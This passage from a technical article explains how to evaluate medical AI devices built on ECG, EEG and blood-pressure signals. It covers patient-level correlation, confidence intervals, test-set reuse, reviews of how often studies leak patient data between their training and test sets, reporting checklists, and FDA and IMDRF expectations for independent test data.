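| 0 | 0 points | 1 | 9,000 | 0.3 points |
| 0.01 | 2.5 points | 11 | 819 | 0.9 points |
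| 0.05 | 5.5 points | 51 | 177 | 1.9 points |
| 0.20 | 11.0 points | 201 | 45 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 24.7 points (each patient all right or all wrong) | 1,000 | 9 | 8.2 points |

A developer who ignores the correlation between results from the same patient would report an accuracy of 93.5% plus or minus 0.5 points. If patients' accuracies vary with a standard deviation of only 5.5 points, the margin is at least 3.6 points. Most such correlations in educational research lie between 0 and 0.20, but there is no reason to expect the same range for a network's errors, so the developer should estimate this correlation from the test results.

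Longer recordings hardly increase the effective sample size. With r = 0.05, recordings ten times as long raise it from 177 to 180, while adding nine patients raises it to 353. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a group is identical and there is no point in measuring more than one of them.

### Correlation that fades with time

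The design effect treats two windows from the same patient as equally correlated whether they are a minute or six hours apart. That is a reasonable approximation when the main difference is between easy and hard patients. When a developer tests a device on later data from one known patient, the correlation between nearby windows matters more. In a first-order autoregressive series, windows k steps apart correlate at aᵏ, where a is the correlation between neighbours. The variance of the average of n windows is then about

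(σ²/n) × (1 + 2a + 2a² + 2a³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + a)/(1 − a),

which makes the effective sample size n(1 − a)/(1 + a). (The approximation requires a recording much longer than the time over which the correlation fades.)

The last 150 windows of one patient's night cover 75 minutes. If the correctness of neighbouring windows correlates at 0.8, the effective sample size is about 17 independent windows (150 × 0.2/1.8). If it correlates at 0.95, the effective sample size is about four.

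Overlapping the windows doesn't increase the effective sample size. If the developer starts a window every second instead of every 30 seconds, n rises from 150 to 4,500. But if the correlation fades at the same rate over time, a rises from 0.8 to 0.9926, and the effective sample size stays at 17.

Real test sets have both kinds of correlation. In the r = 0.05 row, if the remaining variation within each patient has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the effective sample size for nine patients drops from 177 to about 154. With recordings this long, differences between patients still reduce the effective sample size more than correlation between neighbours does.

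### Eight patients out of nine

The version of the patch that diagnoses a lasting heart disease gives one result per patient. If it gets eight out of nine right, its accuracy is 89%. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true accuracy p from the observed share p̂ and the number of patients n:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For eight out of nine, this runs from about 57% to 98%, so the patch could be almost perfect or only slightly better than guessing. (The simpler textbook formula gives 68% to 109%, which is impossible.) Sensitivity is even less certain, because only four of the nine patients have the disease. If the patch detects all four, the interval is 51% to 100%. With 80 out of 90 patients right, the interval for accuracy narrows to between 81% and 94%.

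A maker can use the same formula to work out how many patients a test needs. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* describes a test of a device, already cleared for sale, that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. The test's acceptance criteria, fixed in advance, required the lower ends of the 95% intervals for sensitivity and specificity to exceed 80%. By the Wilson formula, meeting the sensitivity criterion would take at least 16 patients with the condition if the device missed none of them, and more than 60 if it missed one in ten. In that study 8% of participants had the condition, so a test would need about 875 participants to include 70 who had it.

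### Resampling patients

For balanced accuracy or the AUROC, there is no equally simple formula that allows for several windows per patient. Developers can use the bootstrap instead:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the windows and predictions of each patient drawn, and compute the score.
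3. Repeat this, for example 2,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the scores. The rest span the 95% interval.

Drawing individual windows instead would treat them as independent and make the interval far too narrow.

Aggul resampled participants 2,000 times in this way, using predictions from the tests that held people out. On 15,014 windows from 121 children, the best network for ADHD had a balanced accuracy of 0.734 when it gave each child one diagnosis, with an interval from 0.656 to 0.804. If the windows had been independent, the margin would have been about 0.007 either way. A rough calculation that treats the 121 children as independent gives 0.079, close to what Aggul found. For Parkinson's disease, 17,056 windows from 149 adults gave a balanced accuracy of 0.635, with an interval from 0.553 to 0.716.

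Aggul's bootstrap resamples finished predictions without retraining the network, so its intervals don't fully reflect how much the result depends on which people were in the training set. They also don't correct for picking the best of four networks. The bootstrap fails when a small test set contains no errors. If the patch diagnosed all nine patients correctly, every resample would score 100% and the interval would have no width, while the Wilson interval would start at 70%.

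### Windows, events and patients

A developer can score the same predictions in three ways:

| Unit | Sensitivity | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window | Share of abnormal windows flagged | Share of normal windows flagged |
| Event | Share of episodes detected | False alarms per day |
| Patient | Share of sick patients diagnosed as sick | Share of healthy patients diagnosed as sick |

The share of abnormal windows a device flags can differ a lot from the share of episodes it catches. A patch that flags 80% of abnormal windows might flag 16 of the 20 windows in every ten-minute episode, and so catch every episode. Or it might flag every window in four episodes and none in the fifth. Under FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, the choice of unit depends on the intended use and the expected effect on clinical practice. For an alarm, that means measuring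 the share of events detected and the number of false alarms per day.

A specificity that looks excellent per window can be intolerable per day. With 30-second windows, there are 2,880 windows in a day. If all are normal and specificity is 99%, the patch raises 29 false flags a day. Shorter windows make it worse:

| Window | Windows per day | False flags per day at 99% specificity | Specificity needed for one per day |
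| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 2.9 | 99.65% |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 29 | 99.965% |
| 2 seconds | 43,200 | 432 | 99.998% |

Sounding the alarm only after two flags in a row reduces false alarms, but how much depends on whether false flags cluster. If they were independent, the 29 a day would fall to 0.3. But a loose electrode tends to cause several in a row. If each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 29 flags form about six runs a day, and nearly five of those last at least two windows and set off the alarm. The developer therefore has to count false alarms on continuous recordings with the final alarm rule, because they can't be calculated from the specificity per window.

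Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of normal recording. The nine test nights add up to 75 hours. Even if the patch raised no false alarms in that time, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about one a day. The limit would be higher if some wearers are much more prone to false alarms than others.

Scoring by patient requires a rule for combining the results from each patient's windows. Diagnosing anyone who has a single flagged window would work badly, because at 99% specificity a healthy person with 1,000 windows would get ten false flags on average. Aggul compared several better rules, such as averaging the network's outputs or taking a majority vote. For one ADHD network, the simple rules gave accuracies from 71.7% to 75.0%. A small extra model trained to combine the windows raised another network's accuracy from 59.6% to 70.9%, but for Parkinson's disease it did worse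 than simple averaging with all four networks. A developer who picks the rule after seeing the test results can therefore gain several percentage points of accuracy by luck.

A model with a good per-patient score can still produce many false positives when the disease is rare. In the multisite ECG test, only 30.5% of people with a positive result had a weakly pumping heart. That may be acceptable for screening, since the next step is a harmless ultrasound scan. Of those with a negative result, 98.4% were free of the condition, but that figure is high partly because 92% of all participants were free of it.

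### How a test set wears out

All of these intervals assume that the test set played no part in choosing the network. Imagine that a maker trains 20 networks, each of which would diagnose 75% of new patients correctly, and tests them all on the same nine patients. If their errors are independent, each has a 0.75⁹ = 7.5% chance of getting all nine right. The chance that at least one of them does is

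1 − (1 − 0.075)²⁰ = 79%.

| Test patients | True accuracy of every network | Average test score of the best of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 75% | 98% |
| 90 | 75% | 83% |
| 900 | 75% | 78% |

If the networks make similar mistakes, so that any two of their scores correlate at 0.5, the excess with 90 patients falls from about eight points to about six.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* calls it a common technique to keep tuning a model until its test score is acceptable. The MATLAB manual's advice to compare models by their test error encourages this. MathWorks also suggests plotting the test error during training, because the data may be poorly divided if the test and validation errors reach their minimums at very different points. A developer who then redivides the data until the curves agree has used the test set again.

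Picking the best of 20 finished networks is a mild form of test-set reuse. The test score can be inflated more when the developer uses test results to build the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each, labelled them by coin flip, and split them equally between a training set and a test set. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in each, then built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new data in the long run.

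This figure can be checked by hand. The chosen features have an average chance correlation of about 0.015 with the correct label in the test set. Adding up 500 of them shifts the classifier's total by 7.6 towards the correct label, and the total has a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4. The expected accuracy is therefore Φ(7.6/22.4) = 63%. Each feature contributed almost nothing, but together they produced the error even with 10,000 independent test examples.

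In simulations, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018, *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*) found that models could overfit to a reused test set even when the developer saw only one overall score. The same problem can arise after a device goes on sale, if its maker tests each update on the same patients. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*), a team that included FDA staff, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model on 100 test cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. When each change had to pass an ordinary statistical test with a 10% error rate, the developer got at least one approved in 75% of runs. According to the tests, the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

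### Protecting the test set

The safest remedy is to use the test set only once, ideally with someone outside the development team holding the recordings until then. If the device fails, the maker recruits new test patients before trying again. A maker who can't afford a completely new set can mix old and new patients and report the device's score on each group separately. A clearly lower score on the new patients suggests that the developers have tuned the device to the old ones.

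Developers who need several tests can limit how many they run and how much they learn from each. In the scheme that Feng and colleagues studied, the developer learns only whether a change has passed. Even so, the next change can depend on that result, so 15 tests allow for 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible comparisons. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, a threshold so strict that few real improvements could pass.

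Feng and colleagues' methods are less wasteful. When a change passes, its share of the error rate goes to later tests, and the methods also account for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, equal division approved two changes on average and the best new method approved 5.5, though it requires the developer to write down an update plan in advance. Feng and colleagues also compared the methods on models that predict low blood pressure in intensive care, with 500 admissions in the test set. The ranking was the same, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

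Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which lets the developer ask for scores without seeing the test data:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program computes its score on both the training set and the test set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some random noise, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the model hasn't overfit by much.
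3. If they differ by more, the program returns the test score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the pure-noise experiment, this method prevented the false accuracy of 63%. When 20 of the features were related to the label, the analyst could still use it to build a good classifier.

The guarantee is much weaker for small medical test sets. The simpler of the two bounds in the paper's theorem requires about 1.1 million independent test cases for 20 answers accurate to within ten points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The method works with far fewer in practice, as the experiment showed with 10,000, but the proof doesn't cover test sets that small. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a page on the agency's own research, reports that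 Thresholdout reduced the inflation of the AUROC on a relatively small test set but made the reported scores more uncertain. With nine patients, the added noise would make the scores nearly uninformative.

### Other hospitals and future patients

A sealed test set from the hospitals that supplied the training data reflects the same equipment, mix of patients and way of labelling. Testing at another hospital shows how much the score depends on these. *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* describes a network that, like the cleared device, detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. Its AUROC was 0.953 in the internal test at one hospital (95% confidence interval 0.941 to 0.965) and 0.947 in the external test at another (0.943 to 0.951). Sensitivity was slightly higher in the external test, at 91.5% compared with 90.3%. A network can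 therefore perform about as well at a new hospital, but confirming that requires testing it there.

An internal test can also favour a model that generalises less well to data from elsewhere. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* compared models trained on 40,994 ECGs from Stanford. On the Stanford data, a deep neural network had an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.92 for a random forest that used standard ECG measurements. The simpler models generalised better to data from Columbia and the UK Biobank.

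The external score may change because the cases are easier or harder, as with the hypotension network tested in Sweden and Korea. Sensitivity and specificity can also look too high if the threshold is chosen on the external data. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* tested an existing model on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and heart ultrasounds in Leipzig. The AUROC was 0.88 overall, but lower in patients with a fast heartbeat or atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. Sensitivity was 82% and specificity 77% at the threshold that worked best on the Leipzig data. A device with a threshold set in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

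All 42,291 pairs come from one hospital, so they give a precise score for Leipzig but no information about how much scores vary between hospitals. The design effect applies to hospitals as it does to patients, so a few hundred patients from each of ten hospitals can be more informative than tens of thousands from one.

All the Leipzig patients had an ultrasound within a week of their ECG. Doctors usually order an ultrasound because they suspect a problem, so these patients probably differ from the people who would be screened with the device. In a prospective study, the developer finalizes the device first, then recruits people as they arrive and gives all of them the reference test. The study therefore includes people whom no doctor suspected of having the disease, and recordings that a researcher searching an archive might have discarded. It also prevents the developer from choosing test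 cases by their outcome.

Following patients over time can suggest that some apparent false positives were early warnings. In Leipzig, patients whose hearts pumped normally but whom the model rated as high-risk were four times as likely to develop the condition later. Testing whether patients benefit from such warnings requires a trial that randomly assigns them, or their doctors, to use the device or not.

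Prospective evidence also applies only to the kind of recording used in the study. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, limits its recommendations to ten-second, standard 12-lead ECGs, the only kind for which it reports prospective validation for this task. The maker of a wearable ECG patch would need its own prospective study.

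## What published studies leave out

To judge a test score, a reader needs to know how the researchers divided the data. Papers on physiological signals often leave this unclear, and in many of those that explain it, the researchers spread each patient's windows across all the sets.

### How many studies mix patients

Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict a clinical outcome. Their search returned 369 papers. They screened the first 200 and kept 62. In 28 of these (45%), the researchers split the windows at random, and in the other 34 they split by patient. Among the 47 papers with a usable accuracy figure, the median error was 5.60% with random splits and 13.00% with patient-wise splits.

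The two groups of papers studied different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole gap. The true gap could also be larger, because researchers who split by patient and get poor results may never publish them. The two groups had been cited about equally often (medians of 9.0 and 10.5 citations), so a random split apparently didn't hurt a paper's reputation.

Saeb and colleagues excluded 25 papers after reading the full text, including those whose split they couldn't determine. If all 25 had used random splits, the share using them would have been 53 of 87, or 61%.

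In a non-exhaustive search, Brookshire and colleagues found 63 studies, all published since 2018, that used deep neural networks to identify disorders from EEG. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept training and test patients separate. They classed 39 as splitting by window, three as using both methods and four as unclear. But the 39 include papers that described cutting the recordings into windows and didn't mention patients, so some of those researchers may have split by patient without saying so. The 39 also include seizure detectors trained separately for each patient, which can legitimately have the same patient in both sets. At least 17 studies therefore split their data properly, but the other 46 didn't all necessarily get it wrong.

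In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) checked 95 papers from earlier reviews. They found a leaky split in 41 and couldn't tell whether the split was leaky in another 13. In 34 papers, including 14 of those with a leaky split, the researchers had used the test data to select features. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% in papers with either kind of leakage and 86% in papers without.

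That comparison is again between different papers, but six of the papers reported results for both kinds of split on the same data, giving seven direct comparisons. Average accuracy was 99.0% when windows were split at random and 88.1% when no patient was in both the training and test sets, so the models were wrong about 12 times as often on new patients.

### Has practice improved?

*A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 122 papers from 2017 to 2024. The reviewers chose 100 for their citations, including the ten most cited from each of the last three years, and 22 for their focus on small, low-power devices. Only 37 of the 122 studies tested their models exclusively on patients who were not in the training set. One reason may be that the industry standard for testing arrhythmia software specifies the types of heartbeat and the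 performance measures but not how to divide the data, so researchers can follow it and still test on patients from the training set.

Cisnal, Podder and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring*, reviewed 86 studies. Of the 73 that used cross-validation or a held-out set, 48 did not keep training and test patients separate.

| Review | Signal | Studies | Kept patients apart |
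| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saeb and colleagues (2017) | Phones and wearables | 62 | 34 (55%) |
| Brookshire and colleagues (2024) | EEG, several disorders | 63 | 17 (27%) |
| Silva and colleagues (2025) | ECG heartbeats | 122 | 37 (30%) |
| Cisnal and colleagues (2026) | Cuffless blood pressure | 73 | 25 (34%) |
| Racz and Csukly (2026) | EEG, schizophrenia | 95 | 41 (43%) |

The reviews cover different fields and treat unclear papers differently, so the table can't show a trend. Changes within one field are more informative. Cisnal and colleagues list each study with its year and mark those with patient-wise validation. The mark appears on 13 of 48 studies up to 2022, 12 of 21 from 2023, and 3 of 17 from 2024 and 2025. One good year followed by a bad two doesn't amount to improvement. (The marks add up to 28 studies, while the text of the review gives 34, so these counts are approximate.)

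Cisnal and colleagues also argue that the reported errors show signs of leakage. The average signed error for systolic pressure was 0.81 mmHg in patient-wise studies (confidence interval 0.25 to 1.36) and 1.50 mmHg in the others (0.43 to 2.57). This is weak evidence because the intervals overlap and because overestimates and underestimates cancel in a signed average, so a very inaccurate monitor can have an average error of zero. Leakage should also make errors look smaller, but the average error was larger in the studies that were not patient-wise. The count of 48 studies is a much stronger reason for concern.

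A smaller review, *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* (Garrett, Perez and colleagues, 2025), found a similar mixture. Of the 20 studies it listed, it recorded leakage in six, no leakage in eight and "not specified" in five, and left one blank. Its definition of leakage is lenient because it counts only data from the same person within the same 24 hours. One of the six is the reviewers' own study of 30 people. Unlike most studies, it reports the average systolic error both in the leaky test (2.26 mmHg) and when they measured people again several weeks later (9.85 mmHg).

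The evidence for sleep is mostly anecdotal. *MAF-SleepNet*, a paper on classifying sleep disorders, cites seven earlier works that let windows from the same patient into both the training and test sets. It reports the result of splitting by patient, but also the nearly perfect result of splitting as those works did, so that readers can compare it with them. Once a field has published many inflated scores, someone who reports only the patient-wise score will appear to have built a worse model.

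In dementia research, *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* reviewed 46 studies of one public dataset and put 22 in its lowest group for validity, often because they had split their data by window. But implausibly high accuracy was one of the grounds for a low rating, so the review isn't independent evidence that bad methods lead to high scores.

ECG research shows some signs of better reporting. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* found that several major studies had divided the data by patient. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension*, which pools results from many studies, recorded whether each study kept all of a person's ECGs in a single set. If reviewers routinely record this, researchers will have more reason to report it.

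### Leakage across the sciences

Other fields have the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that documented errors in 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected studies. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same mistakes and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, updated in May 2024, has 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

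The higher count doesn't show that leakage became more common. A single review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 studies, and some entries describe one flawed paper but give no count of sound ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- **Training and test data not properly separated.** There is no test set at all, the researchers preprocessed the data or selected features using both sets, or the same example appears in both.
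- **Inputs the model shouldn't have.** One study predicted high blood pressure using information on whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- **A test set that doesn't match the claim.** It contains data from before the training period, it shares patients with the training set, or the researchers chose unrepresentative cases. In a study of autism, for example, leaving out borderline cases made the task easier.

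Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that calling unrepresentative test cases "leakage" stretches the usual meaning of the word. Their definition is useful because it relates the split to the researchers' claims. Sharing patients between the sets counts as leakage only if the researchers make claims about new patients. A reader therefore has to compare the methods section with the claims in the abstract and conclusion to judge whether a 70/15/15 split was wrong.

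Kapoor and Narayanan's own test case was the prediction of civil wars. Four papers had found that complex models performed much better than logistic regression, but after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage. According to Princeton University's page, readers could not have caught these errors from the papers alone and needed the code and data. That is discouraging for research on EEG and schizophrenia, where Racz and Csukly found code for only 3 of 95 papers.

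### The missing facts

Most of what a reader needs would fit in a short paragraph. For the patch that flags abnormal heart rhythms, it could look like this:

| Fact | What its absence hides | What the patch's developer could write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit divided | Whether the test patients were new | Patients; nobody is in more than one set |
| Patients and events per set | How little independent data the test has | 42, 9 and 9 patients; 45 test episodes from 6 patients |
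| Window length and overlap | How much data neighbouring windows share | 30 seconds, no overlap |
| Order of processing | Whether test data influenced the inputs | Split first, then scaled with training averages |
| Use of the validation set | Whether the reported score guided development | For early stopping and the alarm threshold |
| Number of models tried | How lucky the winner may have been | 20 designs compared on validation patients, one tested |
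| Exclusions | Whether the hard cases are missing | 3 of 63 patients, whose patch fell off; no noisy windows removed |
| Results per patient, with intervals | Whether the device fails badly on some people | Sensitivity for each patient; interval from resampling patients |

The unit of splitting is the most important of these omissions, and standard terms don't always reveal it. Saeb and colleagues use "record-wise" for a split that ignores patients. *Multi-Source Causal Invariance for Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation* uses "record-level splitting" for the opposite, keeping all of a person's data in the same set. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that some papers describe splitting by date, by recording or by "dataset". Stating that no patient contributed to more than one set would avoid the confusion.

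The name of a validation method doesn't show whether a study divided its data by person or by window. In *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches*, Ahmed and Noury (2026) scored 245 papers for quality and kept the best 37. Nineteen of these used a single held-out set, ten used cross-validation with several folds, four left out one case at a time, and four didn't say. Ahmed and Noury point out that any of these methods can divide either people or windows. The scale was their own and they set the cut-off after seeing the scores, but it gave credit for good validation, so the 208 papers they rejected are unlikely to be clearer on the whole. The division matters because a network can do much worse on new people. In one study they discuss, a network trained on five people had an error of 14 mg/dL, which rose to between 25 and 69 mg/dL on people it hadn't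 seen.

Cisnal and colleagues found that 13 of 78 studies, particularly those using public databases, didn't say how many people the data came from. Twelve studies gave no ratio for the split. The ratios listed in the review include 75:15:15 and 80:20:20, which add up to 105% and 120%. These errors could be in the studies or in the review. Many other studies give only two numbers, such as 80:20, so readers can't tell whether the researchers tuned the network on part of the 80% or on the test set.

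A reader can sometimes tell from the window counts whether a study split its data by patient or by window. Recordings usually differ in length, so keeping each patient's windows together rarely gives round percentages. *CODE-II*, a dataset of 2.7 million ECG examinations, assigned each patient to one set before adding the examinations, and ended up with 81.4% for training and 18.6% for validation. If a paper's counts match 70%, 15% and 15% to the last window, the researchers probably split by window, though recordings of equal length, like the patch's, would also give round numbers.

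*Protocol-aware dual-view single-channel EEG sleep staging with improved N1 discrimination* shows that good reporting can be brief. It gives the number of people (20), recordings (39) and 30-second windows (42,308), says which person had only one recording, and states that the data were always split by person. Readers can therefore tell that the test rests on 20 independent people.

Racz and Csukly used three public datasets to measure how selecting features before the split, rather than after it, affects accuracy. They reduced each person's data to a single set of features, so a random split couldn't put the same person on both sides. Selecting features before the split raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 10 of the 95 papers they reviewed, they couldn't tell when the features had been selected.

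The number of models tried is harder to recover, because some of them may be in other people's papers. In Racz and Csukly's sample, 43 papers used the same public recordings of 14 patients and 14 healthy people. Suppose 43 teams each built a model with a true accuracy of 60% on new people and tested it once on each of these 28. A single score would have a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 28) = 9.3 percentage points,

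and the best of 43 independent scores would be about 2.2 standard errors above the truth, or close to 80%. Real scores would be correlated, which makes the inflation smaller. But the winning team could have tried only one model, reported everything correctly and still have published a figure that was much too high. Only new recordings can correct this.

Even the reported spread of the errors may be the wrong number. *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality* found that two studies of blood-pressure models had compared the industry limit with the standard deviation of the absolute errors, although the limit applies to the signed errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, dropping the sign shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of

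√(1 − 2/π) = 0.60.

A monitor whose errors have a standard deviation of 13 mmHg would then appear to have one of 7.8, just within the limit of 8. Correcting the mistake would raise the larger of the figures given for these two studies from 3.35 mmHg to about 5.6, so both would still pass if the split was sound.

### Auditing blood-pressure studies

Two studies from 2022 in Cisnal and colleagues' list used a 70:15:15 split. One recorded the pulse wave at the wrist in 33 people and estimated blood pressure without calibration. The other used data from 467 people as well as public hospital recordings, and needed calibration. The list marks only the larger study's split as patient-wise.

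Both studies use the same split ratio, so the ratio does not distinguish them. In the larger study, 15% of participants would be about 70 people. In the smaller one, a patient-wise split would have left about five people in the test set, but without an indication that the split was patient-wise, there is no basis for assuming that the test set included anyone new. This matters more for the smaller study because its method is described as needing no calibration.

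*From PPG to Blood Pressure at the Edge* (2026) describes a network that estimates blood pressure from the pulse wave on a small, low-power chip. It gives much more detail, enough to work out the consequences of its data split. The researchers took 500 recordings from a public dataset, cut them into 129,276 windows of 8.192 seconds with 75% overlap, and randomly assigned 90,493 windows to training and 38,783 to testing. This is a 70/30 split, but the same reasoning applies to 70/15/15.

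An average recording supplies about 259 windows, of which about 181 go into training and 78 into testing. Each window shares samples with three others on either side. The chance that none of these six is in the training set is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, so only a few dozen of the 38,783 test windows have no overlapping training window. The researchers knew of the risk and took a precaution against identical segments in the two sets. But neighbouring windows share only 75% of their samples, so checking for exact copies would miss them.

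Neighbouring windows can also share the same systolic label, which is the highest pressure in the window. Two neighbouring windows together span five stretches of about two seconds each, and share the middle three. If the highest pressure is equally likely to fall in any of the five, there is a 60% chance that it falls in the shared part and gives both windows the same label.

The study therefore measures how well the network estimates pressure in recordings it has largely trained on, not its error on a new wearer. A better split of the same data would only partly fix this. According to Cisnal and colleagues, the public dataset doesn't retain patient identifiers, so researchers could keep each recording within one split but couldn't be sure that two recordings came from different people. Eight of the studies in their review used this dataset, and none used MIMIC-BP, a newer one that keeps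 the identifiers.

The researchers also excluded recordings with pressure peaks above 200 mmHg as abnormal. Some of these were probably faulty, but others may have come from patients with very high blood pressure, for whom a correct reading is especially important. The researchers reported this rule, so readers at least know that the score doesn't cover these recordings.

*Peak-Independent Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Using a Smart Sock* reports two tests of its model. The first kept all of a person's windows in the same fold, which is the right test for a new wearer, and the study describes it as the more conservative. The second assigned windows to folds individually, which the study presents as monitoring after an initial calibration with a cuff.

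Cross-validation by window doesn't reproduce that situation, because the model estimates a person's pressure in the first minutes after training on that person's later labelled windows, which a real wearer wouldn't supply. The patient-wise result is still informative, and the study reports both results, so readers can choose the one that fits their purpose.

### Checklists

Several checklists now cover this kind of research. TRIPOD+AI is for papers on prediction models, STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge a prediction study's risk of bias. How much they help with data splitting depends on how specifically a paper answers them. The sentence "70% of the data was for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing" could describe any of the three ways of dividing the data from the patch's 60 patients.

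There is little evidence on how often studies report whether the same patients were in the training and test sets. The supporting material for *REFORMS* (2024), Princeton University's checklist for research that uses machine learning in any field, cites a review by Navarro and colleagues (2022) of 152 medical papers from 2018 and 2019. In that review, 98% of the papers met the original TRIPOD requirement to report the source of the data, but a paper can name the hospital and the years of recording without saying whether the two sets shared patients.

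Risk-of-bias ratings can also reveal little about how a study split its data. *Transforming hypoglycemia prediction in adult type 1 diabetes* used the original PROBAST and rated 88.9% of studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias, mainly because many had analysed existing data instead of collecting it for the purpose. Only 18 of the 42 models had been tested on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence for Glucose Prediction and Glycemic Management in Diabetes* applied PROBAST+AI and listed validation, sample size and the choice of participants among the main concerns. A reader who sees "high risk" in such a review still has to open the original study to find out whether its test patients were also in the training data.

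Cisnal and colleagues rated the risk of bias in validation separately and found a low risk in none of the 86 studies. They rated 63% as unclear and 37% as high. A low rating apparently required both complete reporting and a fully independent outside group of patients, so a study with a sound patient-wise split could still be rated "unclear".

More specialised forms have more specific questions. Kapoor and Narayanan's "model info sheet" has 21 questions based on their types of leakage, and researchers have to argue that each type is absent. Racz and Csukly's checklist has separate entries for data partitioning, feature selection and tuning, and they completed it for their own experiments. Cisnal and colleagues' "BP-Card" for cuffless monitors has different sections for calibrated and calibration-free devices, and includes a comparison with a simple baseline, which would show whether a monitor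 does little more than repeat its calibration reading.

A form can still collect misleading answers. The smart-sock study describes both of its tests under the heading "Leakage-Safe Evaluation Protocols", and the low-power chip study describes its precaution as a way to mitigate leakage, so both teams could have ticked a box saying they had dealt with the problem. The form would be harder to fill in wrongly if it asked how many people were in the test set and how many of them were also in the training set.

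## What regulators ask for and what device summaries disclose

A regulator can ask a maker for the facts that papers leave out, and can keep the device off the market until it gets them. In the United States, the patch would probably go through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device can go through a De Novo request instead, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. In each case, the FDA can learn much more about the test data than the public can.

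### Independent in what respect?

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which FDA and its counterparts abroad coordinate, set out ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The fourth is that training and test sets should be "appropriately independent of one another". Developers should address all potential sources of dependence, including patients, sites and data acquisition. Riskier devices need more external validation.

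A random window split of the patch's recordings leaves all three named sources of dependence in place, because the test windows come from the same patients, hospitals and equipment as the training windows. A patient-wise split removes only the dependence from shared patients. The principle doesn't list time, which makes neighbouring windows dependent, but "all potential sources" must include it.

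The word "appropriately" is useful for some devices. A glucose forecaster that learns from its wearer should be tested on later data from the same people, so requiring complete independence between patients would be wrong. But the word also lets a manufacturer argue that random windows were independent enough.

FDA is more specific in its guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future updates to a device and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A law firm's summary of the previous version, King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), quotes that version's definition of test data. Under this definition, test data are never used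 to train the algorithm. They should be independent of the training and tuning data, and should generally come from several sites that supplied neither.

That is a stricter standard than a patient-wise split. In the 42/9/9 division, the nine test patients come from the same two hospitals as the other 51, so testing on them wouldn't meet FDA's general expectation, even though the network has never trained on their data.

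The definition doesn't settle how often a maker may use the same test patients. According to King & Spalding, a failed performance test blocks an update only if the failure is "unresolvable", which excludes failures the maker traces to a cause unrelated to the plan. The maker can then presumably fix the problem and test again. Testing on the same patients again would be the kind of reuse that let harmful changes through in Feng and colleagues' simulations. FDA recommends that plans describe how the maker sequesters its test data (keeps them away from the developers) and give descriptive statistics for each data set, such as means and medians. Those statistics wouldn't show how many times the maker had used the data.

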